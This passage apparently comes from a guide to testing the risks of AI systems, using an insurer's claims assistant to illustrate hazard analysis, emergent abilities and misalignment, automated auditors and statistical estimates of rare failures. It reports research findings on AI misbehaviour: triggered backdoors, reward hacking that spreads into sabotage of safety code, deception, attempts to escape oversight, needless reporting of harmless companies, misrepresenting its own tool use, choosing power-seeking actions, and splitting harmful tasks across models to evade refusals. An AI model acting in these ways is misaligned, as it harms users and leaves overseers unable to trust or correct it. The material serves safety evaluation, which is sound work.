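Combining models can also create abilities that none of them has alone. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) demonstrated this by pairing capable models that refused harmful requests with weaker models that would comply but couldn't do the difficult parts. An attacker could split a harmful task into pieces, giving the difficult but harmless ones to the capable model and the easy but malicious ones to the weak model. The combination produced hacking scripts, vulnerable code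 and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model did alone. The capable model need not produce anything harmful itself, so a developer that tests only its own model will underestimate what people can do with it.

Harm can also come from many systems making similar decisions, even if nobody intends it. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm ranked the same applicants and interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of this overlap is reasonable, because good judges should agree about who is unsuitable. But where the models share a mistake, the same person is rejected everywhere, and testing any one firm's model can't reveal this.

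Agents that respond to one another create feedback. Neumann and Singh note that one agent's choices can influence another's later decisions, so testing a single path is not enough. Suppose a hospital's billing agent resends a claim if it gets no reply within ten seconds. The insurer's assistant sometimes takes twelve seconds to answer, and it treats each message as a new claim. Both agents behave as designed, but the insurer pays twice. Neither organisation would find this problem by testing its own agent unless the test reproduced the other agent's timing.

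### Looking for unsafe interactions

An insurer has to identify such interactions before it can test them. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding ways that a system can become dangerous even if no part breaks. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) traces it to an accident model proposed in the early 2000s by Nancy Leveson, one of the two researchers behind the 27-program experiment. Analysts treat safety as a matter of control, so they identify who or what gives instructions, what those instructions affect, and what information comes back.

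*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) sets out four steps that the insurer could apply to one function of its assistant, the payment of reimbursements.

STPA starts by naming the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a system state that would lead to a loss in bad enough conditions. *E-LENS* (2025), which applies STPA to AI ethics, distinguishes hazards from losses on the grounds that nothing bad has happened yet in a hazard state. Here the loss is that a customer's medical information reaches someone else. The hazard is that the assistant has prepared a message containing one patient's details to send to another person. Inverting the hazard gives the safety constraint that the assistant must never prepare such a message.

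Next the insurer draws the control structure. The classifier decides whether to send a request to the payment tool. The tool pays the claim, sends the customer a confirmation and reports back that the payment succeeded. Suppose the diagram shows that the two filters check only text from the language model, so the payment tool's confirmations reach customers unchecked.

The third step is to ask how each instruction could be unsafe. Mylius lists four possibilities, which the insurer can apply to the classifier's instruction to the payment tool:

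| Problem with the instruction | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | A customer asks for a reimbursement, but the classifier treats it as a general question and nobody pays the claim |
| Given when it causes a hazard | A man asks about an old family policy. The classifier treats this as a claim, and the confirmation names his former wife and her clinic |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The classifier sends the request before the assistant has identified the customer, and the tool uses a claim from the previous conversation |
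| Lasts too long or stops too soon | The tool keeps a claim open after the customer changes the subject, and adds its details to the next confirmation |

The fourth step is to work out how each of these could happen. The classifier might mishandle the question about the family policy because its training examples included no divorced couples. The mistake could continue for months because the payment tool reports only that a payment succeeded, not whose name appeared on the confirmation. The insurer's fault tree did not include this route to a disclosure. The insurer could close the route by sending confirmations through the filters, or by having the payment tool compare the patient's name with the customer's.

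STPA doesn't produce a probability. To add this route to its risk estimate, the insurer would have to run many questions about family policies through the assistant and count the bad confirmations.

Evidence that STPA works comes mainly from outside AI. Mylius describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying it to the reliability of an online service. They found defects whose earlier discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". Mylius also applied STPA to a published plan for controlling an untrusted AI agent inside an AI company, and concluded that it can identify causes of failure that a less structured analysis may miss. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to derive safety constraints for advanced AI, including one that requires safeguards to match the model's actual capabilities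 and autonomy at all times. These studies show that analysts can use STPA on AI systems, but they don't measure how many accidents it prevents or how much it misses.

The method also needs agreement about what counts as a loss. That is easy for an aircraft, since everyone agrees that a crash is bad. *From Silos to Systems* points out that people often disagree about the harms of AI, and that an AI system's capabilities can be probabilistic. The insurer will easily agree that disclosing a diagnosis is a loss, but it might find it harder to decide whether an answer that discourages a customer from making a doubtful claim also counts as a loss.

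### NIST's draft framework for system tests

AI systems differ too much for one standard set of tests to suit them all. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), announced on 7 August, sets out a method for designing tests around a particular system. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". The public comment period ended on 6 October.

*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the framework's four stages as "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate". An organisation first decides what it needs to know, then designs the tests, runs them, and works out what the results mean for its decision. NIST calls the finished assessment a TEVV-Athlon. It consists of Events and Tools that produce data on Blocks, which relate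 to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

The insurer's objective would be to learn how often the assistant shows one customer's records to another. One Event might be a day of simulated conversations that includes mistyped policy numbers and old family policies. A Tool might be a program that searches every answer and confirmation for details from the wrong file. The results would supply data for a Block on privacy. In the last stage, the insurer would ask what the simulation had left out, such as customers who try to get other people's records.

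Marks, a risk consultant, highlights the draft's warning about Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can stop being a good one when it becomes a target. If the insurer rewarded its contractor for a low disclosure rate in the simulation, the contractor might tune the classifier to the simulated customers. The draft recommends combining several kinds of evaluation and testing in real-world conditions. It gives organisations a procedure for choosing tests, but a company that starts with the wrong question can follow it and still measure the wrong risk.

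### End-to-end tests and component tests

An end-to-end test sends a request through the whole assistant and checks what the customer would see. It can catch a bad interaction that nobody has thought of, if the test requests trigger it. But it is inefficient for studying rare failures. At 5.5 disclosures per million requests, a test of 10,000 ordinary requests would have about a 95% chance of showing none.

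Component tests can start partway along the chain. Instead of waiting for the document search to make a mistake, the insurer could write 1,000 drafts that contain another customer's records and give them directly to the filters. If each filter missed about 100, the insurer would have a reasonable estimate of each miss rate in an afternoon. But it would learn nothing about interactions if it gave each filter a different set of drafts or recorded only the totals.

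The most informative test lies between the two. MITRE (2023), a non-profit that does research for the US government, advises testing systems with several AI components at three levels: the component, the integration of components, and the user. For an integration test, the insurer would give both filters the same 1,000 drafts and record which ones each filter missed. If each missed 100 and both missed the same 55, the correlation would be:

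(0.055 − 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

This works without any information from the vendors about the models inside their filters. The drafts have to resemble those the assistant actually produces, because the correlation and the miss rates both depend on the mix of cases.

When an end-to-end test reveals a disclosure, the insurer needs a record of what each part received and returned. It can then repeat the request with one part's output corrected and see whether the disclosure disappears. With the mistyped policy number, the disclosure disappears if the search returns "no match" or if the model checks the name on the file. The harm needed both suppliers' parts to fail, so there is no point arguing over which one was at fault. The insurer can make whichever change is cheaper and more reliable, then run the whole test again in case the change has affected something else.

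## Searching for behaviour that nobody foresaw

Almost every test of the claims assistant so far has looked for one failure that the insurer named in advance, the disclosure of one customer's records to another. If the assistant also discouraged elderly customers from appealing against rejected claims, it could still pass all of those tests, because none of them checks for this.

Even a named behaviour can be hard to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) points out that AI researchers often report a benchmark score as if it were the ability itself, although changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift the score drastically. People can at least question the score from a poor test, but they have no score at all for a behaviour they haven't thought of.

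### The dispute over emergent abilities

Some abilities seem to be missing from smaller models and present in larger ones, so a developer may not be able to predict them by studying small models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls such abilities emergent and collects dozens of examples. The GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters, when their scores jumped.

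Results on the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, show how easily people can misread a model's failure. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later did better than guessing without a major change of architecture.

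Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied in 2023 that the jumps usually come from the way researchers score the answers. If a task has *L* steps, a model gets each one right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, then:

P(every step right) = p^L

Suppose that identifying a patient from a file with the name removed takes ten correct inferences. Five successive versions of the hosted model improve by the same amount each time:

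| Version | Each inference right | Average wrong inferences per file | Patient identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 4.5 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 65% | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 75% | 2.5 | 5.6% |
| 4 | 85% | 1.5 | 19.7% |
| 5 | 95% | 0.5 | 59.9% |

An evaluator who counts only identified patients sees almost none in the first two versions and a large jump in the last, while one who counts wrong inferences sees a steady decline. A small test exaggerates the jump, because version 1 has a 78% chance of identifying nobody in 100 files, which would make it seem to lack the ability entirely.

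Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real models. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, the jump became a smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance on the original all-or-nothing score. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities Wei and colleagues had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the target exactly, and the other gives credit only if the model's top choice is correct.

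Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models assigned increasing probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. But they doubted that a lack of partial credit fully explained the jumps in scores, since jumps also occur on tasks where the model only chooses a label.

Later experiments support that doubt. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared them by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. On four sets of exam questions and maths problems, all the models performed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues also scored the two sets of exam questions by the probability that the models gave to the correct option, a continuous measure,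 and the threshold remained. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once.

So the choice of score explains many of the reported jumps but probably not all of them. The all-or-nothing score still matters even when a smooth one is available. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) observes that the outcome people care about is often discontinuous itself. A model that gets nine of the ten inferences right has still not identified the patient. The insurer should use the average number of wrong inferences to anticipate the ability, and the share of patients identified to estimate the harm.

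However, an evaluator can only choose a smoother score for a task that is already on the list. Wei and colleagues note that developers don't explicitly train models for these tasks, and that we probably don't know all the tasks that models can do.

### Forecasting when an ability will appear

Snell and colleagues tried to predict the point at which a named ability would appear, using only models that still performed at chance. They found that fine-tuning a weak model on a task brings the ability out earlier, and that more fine-tuning data brings it out earlier still. They describe performance as flat until the pre-training loss *L* falls below a threshold *E*, after which it rises in a straight line:

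performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Here *B* is the starting level and *A* is the slope. The threshold depends on *D*, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The researchers fine-tuned models with different amounts of data, fitted the constants, and extrapolated down to the handful of examples a user might put in a prompt. In some cases this correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability. The method needs training examples of the task, so it can't predict an ability that nobody has described.

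A forecast for a given size of model may also be wrong for a particular training run. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, compared ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs at each size differed only in their random starting values. On a simple repetition task, all ten models at each of the two largest sizes acquired the ability, though at different times, but some of the smaller models never did. The ability appeared when a model learned which parts of the text to attend to, and copying those attention patterns into an earlier version of the same model recovered most of the ability. A developer that retrains a model from scratch therefore needs to repeat the tests, even if the recipe is the same.

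Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to forecast when individual training runs would produce induction, the ability to notice that a sequence has occurred before and continue it in the same way. He trained 30 tiny two-layer language models on an artificial language. A simpler mechanism, which attends to the previous token, forms first. When it appeared, Howe could forecast induction a median of 975 training steps ahead, or about 15% of the run. In all 15 runs not used to set the forecast's margin of error, induction arrived within the predicted interval of about 300 steps. The training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

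Howe also built models that could never learn induction, to check for false alarms. The original warning sign gave no false alarms on the first 15. But when he designed a language in which the simpler mechanism was useful for other reasons, the sign gave a false alarm on all ten models that couldn't learn induction. Requiring a behavioural sign at the same time removed the false alarms. Forecasting induction a fixed number of steps after the warning sign also failed when he changed the training speed, so he switched to a proportional rule that predicts induction at about 1.19 times the step at which the sign appears. This rule was right for all five new runs he tested it on.

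This is good evidence that some forecasts are possible, but it covers only one ability in very small models. Howe writes that the method can't be used on the most advanced models because most worrying abilities have no known warning sign, and because a large developer usually has a single training run, with no blocked copies to reveal false alarms.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour in ways not obviously connected to the training task. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave the best-known example its name in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples contained no political opinions or threats.

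The researchers then asked the model open questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. In some, it recommended that AI enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice to a bored user. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%.

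They used other training sets to find out what caused the change:

| Fine-tuning data | Effect on the open questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no warning to the user | About 20% misaligned answers |
| Secure code | Practically none |
| Insecure code that the user requests for a computer security class | Practically none |
| Conversations in which the assistant complies with harmful requests | Far fewer misaligned answers than with insecure code, though the model accepted more harmful requests |

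The third row is the most informative because the code was just as insecure, but the user had a legitimate reason to want it. Insecure code alone therefore didn't cause the change, which depended on the assistant appearing to deceive the user. In another experiment, the model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger was present. It then gave misaligned answers to the open questions almost exclusively when the trigger was present.

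At a rate of 6%, an evaluator who asked 50 independent questions would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. An evaluator who tested only the model's code could have run thousands of tests without seeing any.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with other data in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. Training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of dangerous sports produced misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, so the effect doesn't depend on anything peculiar to code. It also appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters.

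One explanation is that the model learns to play a bad character, because this fits the training examples more easily than learning to be bad at one task. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), of OpenAI, found evidence for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They identified a feature in GPT-4o's internal activity associated with morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the model more misaligned, and weakening it made the model less so. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour. Soligo and colleagues later found that general misalignment is more stable than the narrow kind, which fits this explanation.

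The effect can also arise without a dataset of bad examples. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), of Anthropic, gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. When it learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage other work, including code for AI safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting greatly reduced the wider misalignment, although the model still cheated. Both here and in the security class experiment, the behaviour led to less misalignment elsewhere when the instructions made it legitimate.

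The insurer could run into this problem if it had a model fine-tuned on old letters to customers, some of which wrongly told people they had no right to appeal. A check of the new model's letters might find false statements about appeals, but wouldn't show whether the model had also started giving bad advice about chest pain. After any fine-tuning, the insurer should therefore also test the model on questions well outside the training task.

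### Automated auditors

People can write only so many unusual questions, so developers now use language models to search for bad behaviour. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for this. A researcher writes a short instruction, such as "see whether the model will hide a mistake from its manager". A model called the auditor invents the details, plays the user and simulates any tools. It can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A second model, the judge, scores the transcript for various kinds of worrying behaviour, and a person reads those with the highest scores.

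Anthropic first used Petri with 111 such instructions on 14 models and found cases of deception, attempts to escape oversight and cooperation with harmful requests. The auditor also placed models in fictional companies with apparent wrongdoing. Some models tried to report the company even when its conduct was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. These models may have been reacting to the style of the story, but a test that included only real crimes would have made them look vigilant.

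Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, measures a behaviour that someone has already named. It takes a description of the behaviour, generates many scenarios that might provoke it, runs them and reports how often it occurs. In Anthropic's trials, Bloom distinguished ordinary models from ones with a planted quirk in nine of ten cases. The tenth quirk was self-promotion, and a manual check showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often.

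The insurer could use the tools one after the other. If Petri found a transcript in which the assistant talked a customer out of an appeal, Bloom could produce hundreds of similar conversations to show whether this behaviour was rare or common. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a similar sequence for any adversarial testing. People or automated attackers first explore freely, and the organisation then turns selected successful attacks into fixed tests that it can repeat on later versions.

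The judge's errors limit what a search can show. Suppose 10 of 2,000 transcripts contain a failure. The judge catches nine of them but also flags about 40 of the other 1,990, or 2%. Only nine of the 49 flagged transcripts contain real failures, so someone has to read all 49 before reporting a rate. Missed failures are worse than false alarms, because nobody reads the transcripts the judge doesn't flag. In Anthropic's tests of Bloom, the best judge model's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores, where 1 is perfect agreement, but that came from only 40 transcripts. The judge may also share blind spots with the model it grades, as the insurer's two filters might.

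The scenarios also limit what an audit can find. An auditor can improvise, but it starts from instructions that people wrote and tends to produce stories typical of language models. If the story seems artificial, the model being tested may recognise it as a test. An audit of the hosted model alone would also miss failures caused by interactions between the assistant's parts. Real conversations can reveal behaviour that no scenario writer would invent. For example, OpenAI replayed past conversations using a new model and found "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search.

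### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

When a search stops finding new failures, it may be nearly complete, or it may have recently missed others by chance. Statisticians can estimate how much remains to be found using a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Ecologists use it to estimate how likely they are to find a new species.

Suppose the insurer collects 2,000 transcripts from an automated auditor and sorts the failures into 37 kinds. Sixteen kinds appear three or more times, seven appear twice and 14 appear once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next transcript reveals a new kind is:

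kinds seen exactly once / number of tests = 14 / 2,000 = 0.7%

This works because any of the 2,000 transcripts could have been read last. The last one would have revealed a new kind of failure only if no other transcript contained that kind. If each transcript contains at most one kind, this is true of 14 of them, so about 14 in 2,000 transcripts reveal a new kind at this stage of the search. The insurer should expect to read about 143 more to find the next one.

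In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) brought this method to fuzzing, software testing in which a program called a fuzzer feeds another program huge numbers of random inputs. He ran a fuzzer on an image-processing program and counted each distinct path through the code as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about seven in a million. After 24 hours it was about eight in ten million. The fuzzer had caused no crashes, and a crash would have counted as a new species, so these figures were also upper limits on the chance that the next input would cause a crash.

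Böhme also estimated how many species remained. If *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen once and *f*₂ the number seen twice, then for a large sample the number still unseen is about:

f₁² / (2 × f₂)

For the insurer, this gives 14² / (2 × 7) = 14 kinds beyond the 37 it has found. This figure is best treated as a minimum, because many extremely rare kinds may leave no trace in the sample.

The 0.7% figure assumes, among other things, that the next test comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Böhme points out that his estimates cover only inputs that the fuzzer can generate. Similarly, the insurer's figure covers only further transcripts from the same auditor, with the same instructions and the same version of the assistant. If the transcripts had been a random sample of ordinary requests, 0.7% would mean that about 7,000 requests a month involved a kind of failure that the insurer had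 never seen.

The tests also have to be independent, but in a good search they usually aren't, because the search builds on what it has already found. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, studied fuzzers that adapt in this way. They found that the usual estimators substantially understate the remaining risk, and that an engineer who relied on them might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety. An auditor that learns from its earlier successes could likewise lead the insurer to underestimate the risk.

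If one test can reveal several kinds of failure at once, the estimate may be too high. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give the example of an imaginary program whose hundredth test reaches a long, unexplored stretch of code. After that test, 1,021 pieces of code have run exactly once. The ordinary estimate divides this by 100 and gets 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that ran at least one of those pieces, which gives 3 / 100, or 3%. On eight real programs, their method's median error was one fifth of the ordinary estimate's. If the insurer's 14 rare failures all occurred in nine transcripts, the corrected figure would be 9 / 2,000, or 0.45%.

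The insurer also has to decide what counts as a distinct kind of failure. A biologist has some basis for telling two species of beetle apart, but "wrong advice about appeals" could be one kind of failure or a dozen. Finer categories produce more kinds seen only once, which raises the estimate. The insurer should set its sorting rules before it counts, and have two people sort the same transcripts to see how much they disagree. The count will also leave out any failure the judge misses, and can include false alarms as rare new kinds.

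The estimate also depends on chance. Another 2,000 transcripts could easily contain 10 or 18 kinds seen once, giving 0.5% or 0.9%. A guarantee that holds for every possible distribution is much weaker. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) quotes a bound under which the true chance of a new kind after 2,000 independent tests has at most a 5% probability of exceeding its average value by more than 3.9 percentage points. That margin is more than five times the 0.7% estimate.

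Researchers have used Good–Turing methods on language models, but for other purposes. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) applies them to the different meanings a model's answers to a single prompt might have. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) tests several estimators on 15 answers to one question about oil producers. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) estimates how much knowledge a model has beyond what it has shown, using a smoothed version because the plain estimate varies too much from sample to sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the method in a theory that links false statements to facts that occur only once in the training data. No published study seems to apply it to the kinds of failure found in an audit, so nobody knows how accurate the insurer's 0.7% would be.

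Like any failure rate, the estimate also leaves out severity. The insurer could still get some use from the method by splitting its testing budget. One part would pay for tests drawn from a fixed list of instructions, run in random order and without learning from the results, and the estimate would use only those tests. The rest would pay for an auditor that follows up every promising lead, which is a better way to find failures. If the auditor kept finding serious kinds of failure that the fixed tests had missed, the insurer would know that its list of instructions was too narrow, however low the estimate was.

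## Estimating how often a known failure will occur

Once the insurer can name a failure, it can test for it and count how often it happens. For the most serious failures the count will usually be zero, since a failure that happens once in a million requests is unlikely to show up in a few thousand tests. The insurer then needs to know how high the true rate could still be.

### What a clean test record proves

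Suppose the assistant answers *n* test requests without disclosing anyone else's records. If the true rate of disclosure is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996.)

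After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 1,000. The assistant handles a million requests a month, so the test results are consistent with as many as 1,000 disclosures a month. To bound the expected number at one a month, the insurer would need about three million clean tests, equal to three months of traffic. One failure among the tests would raise the bound to about 4.7 divided by the number of tests, and the insurer would then need 4.7 million tests with no second failure.

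After 3,000 clean tests, the true number of failures might be 1,000 a month, or one, or none, so the bound is not an estimate. The insurer's fault tree predicted one a month, and 3,000 tests are too few to support or contradict that prediction.

Three million tests may be affordable, because a program can compare the policy numbers in each answer with the customer's own, but it is harder to find three million independent requests. If staff write 30 questions and software rewords each of them 100 times, the insurer has 3,000 tests. But if all the versions of a question always succeed or fail together, those tests give only as much information as 30, and the bound is 10%. The bound also holds only if the check catches every failure. If it catches 80% of them, the bound rises to 3/(0.8n).

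### Test requests that differ from real ones

The rule of three also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose that every disclosure comes from a question about an old family policy, and that these questions make up 1% of real requests but only 0.1% of the insurer's 30,000 tests. Only 30 tests then cover these questions, so even if every test passes, the failure rate on them could be as high as 3/30, or 10%. Customers ask 10,000 of these questions a month, so the limit is 1,000 disclosures a month, compared with the 100 calculated from all 30,000 tests.

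An insurer that knows which requests are risky can use the mismatch to its advantage through stratified sampling, which means concentrating tests on the risky group and then multiplying the result by that group's share of real traffic. If all 30,000 tests were about old family policies and all were clean, the bound for those questions would be one in 10,000, or one disclosure a month. That is as low a bound as three million ordinary tests would give, but it covers only disclosures from that group, and the insurer would learn nothing about the other 99% of requests.

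### Forecasting from near misses

A pass-or-fail count also leaves out near misses. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model may answer the same question safely 9,999 times and badly once. *Elicitation probability* is the chance that one output sampled for a given input shows the behaviour in question. A question with an elicitation probability of 1% is far more worrying than one with a probability of one in a billion, but the model will probably pass a single test on either.

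Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict failures in deployments much larger than the test. The more questions people ask, the riskier the riskiest of them is likely to be. To forecast how fast that risk grows, the researchers convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

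Jones and colleagues then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. Under fairly general conditions, the number of questions needed to reach a given score grows exponentially with the score, once the score is high enough. The highest scores therefore fall roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of questions. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the size of the deployment.

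Suppose the insurer asks the hosted model 1,000 questions and uses output probabilities to calculate how likely each reply was to name the wrong customer. The riskiest 1% of questions have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1% have a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. Between those two points, −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is a drop of one third. A straight line means that it drops by another third each time the number of questions grows tenfold:

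| Number of questions | −log p | Score | Elicitation probability of the riskiest question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.065 |

Without the double logarithm, someone might assume that the probability would keep rising a hundredfold at each step, as it did from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and so predict 1% at 10,000 questions and 100% at 100,000.

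Adding up the probabilities along the fitted curve gives about 1.3 wrongly addressed replies in a million requests, even though the riskiest request has only a 6.5% chance of producing one. Most of the risk is spread over a few hundred requests, each of which the model will probably answer properly. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that the total risk could be high when no single question was likely to cause a failure.

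They tested the method on questions designed to extract information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 questions for each. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 questions to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

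The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. Overestimating is safer, because a developer that underestimates a risk may release a model it would otherwise have held back.

In another experiment, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet thousands of sets of instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant. They then asked it to choose between two actions, one of which would gain it power or keep it running. The forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve.

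All these forecasts assume that test and deployment inputs come from the same source. The researchers varied the number of questions but not the kind. In real use, attackers change their questions after seeing what fails, and customers find new uses for a product. The forecast also rests on only ten points, so a different sample of 1,000 questions could give a noticeably different line.

Elicitation probabilities can be hard to obtain. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one harmful sentence, which is quick but ignores other wordings of the same information. They also sampled each question 100 or 500 times and counted the harmful answers. This is closer to what a developer wants to know, and 75% of the time the forecasts were right about whether the highest probability would exceed one half. But a question with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 has a 95% chance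 of producing no harmful answers in 500 attempts, so it usually looks the same as a perfectly safe one.

### Sampling from a model altered to misbehave

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first measured how much evaluators can miss by checking only one answer per request. They gave 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models, without trying to bypass the models' safety training. They recorded each model's most likely answer to each request, then sampled 10,000 more.

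| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B seem equally safe on one attempt. With repeated attempts, a user could get a harmful answer to about three quarters of the requests from Llama-3.1-8B and under two thirds from Qwen2.5-7B.

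Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They sample from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves often, then correct for the alteration. If the original model gives answer *x* with probability *p(x)* and the altered one gives it with probability *q(x)*, each harmful answer counts as *p(x)*/*q(x)* of a failure:

estimated probability = (sum of p(x)/q(x) over the harmful answers) / (number of samples)

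Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model gives it once in ten. Each time the altered model gives the answer, we count 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001, of a failure. In 500 samples the altered model should give it about 50 times, so the estimate is about 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.0001, which is the original model's rate. If we took 500 samples from the original model instead, the answer would probably never appear.

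To make the altered copy, the researchers compare the original model's activations on safe and unsafe examples, then add the average difference to the activations as the model writes. They then bring the copy closer to the original by mixing the two models' word choices or letting the original take over after the first few words, because the copy must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original might give. If the original sometimes leaks a diagnosis in a polite aside, but the copy almost always leaks it in a blunt list, the polite version will seldom appear in the sample. The estimate will usually be too low, and will jump when the polite version does appear, because that one answer is given so much weight.

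The results generally matched those from brute-force sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues also used the method to test the effect of rewording, with another model paraphrasing each request 25 times. Llama-3.1-8B's probability of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in eight million, but for the most dangerous paraphrase it was 28%. An estimate for one wording is therefore a very poor guide to the risk when another customer words the request differently.

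Estimates for many wordings are more useful. If one request in 1,000 has more than a 1% chance of a harmful answer, then 1,000 requests have a 63% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.999^1,000). Angell and colleagues measured 30% of their paraphrases and used this approach to predict the risk in the other 70% quite accurately. But they had split one set of paraphrases at random, so the two parts were as similar as test and deployment inputs can be.

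The method needs the model's weights, so the insurer can't use it on the hosted model, though the developer, or an auditor working on the developer's servers, could. It also depends on a second model to judge which answers are harmful. If the true rate of harmful answers is one in 10,000, a judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 would produce about ten false alarms for every harmful answer. So far, Angell and colleagues have tested the method only on single replies from models that don't reason at length before answering.

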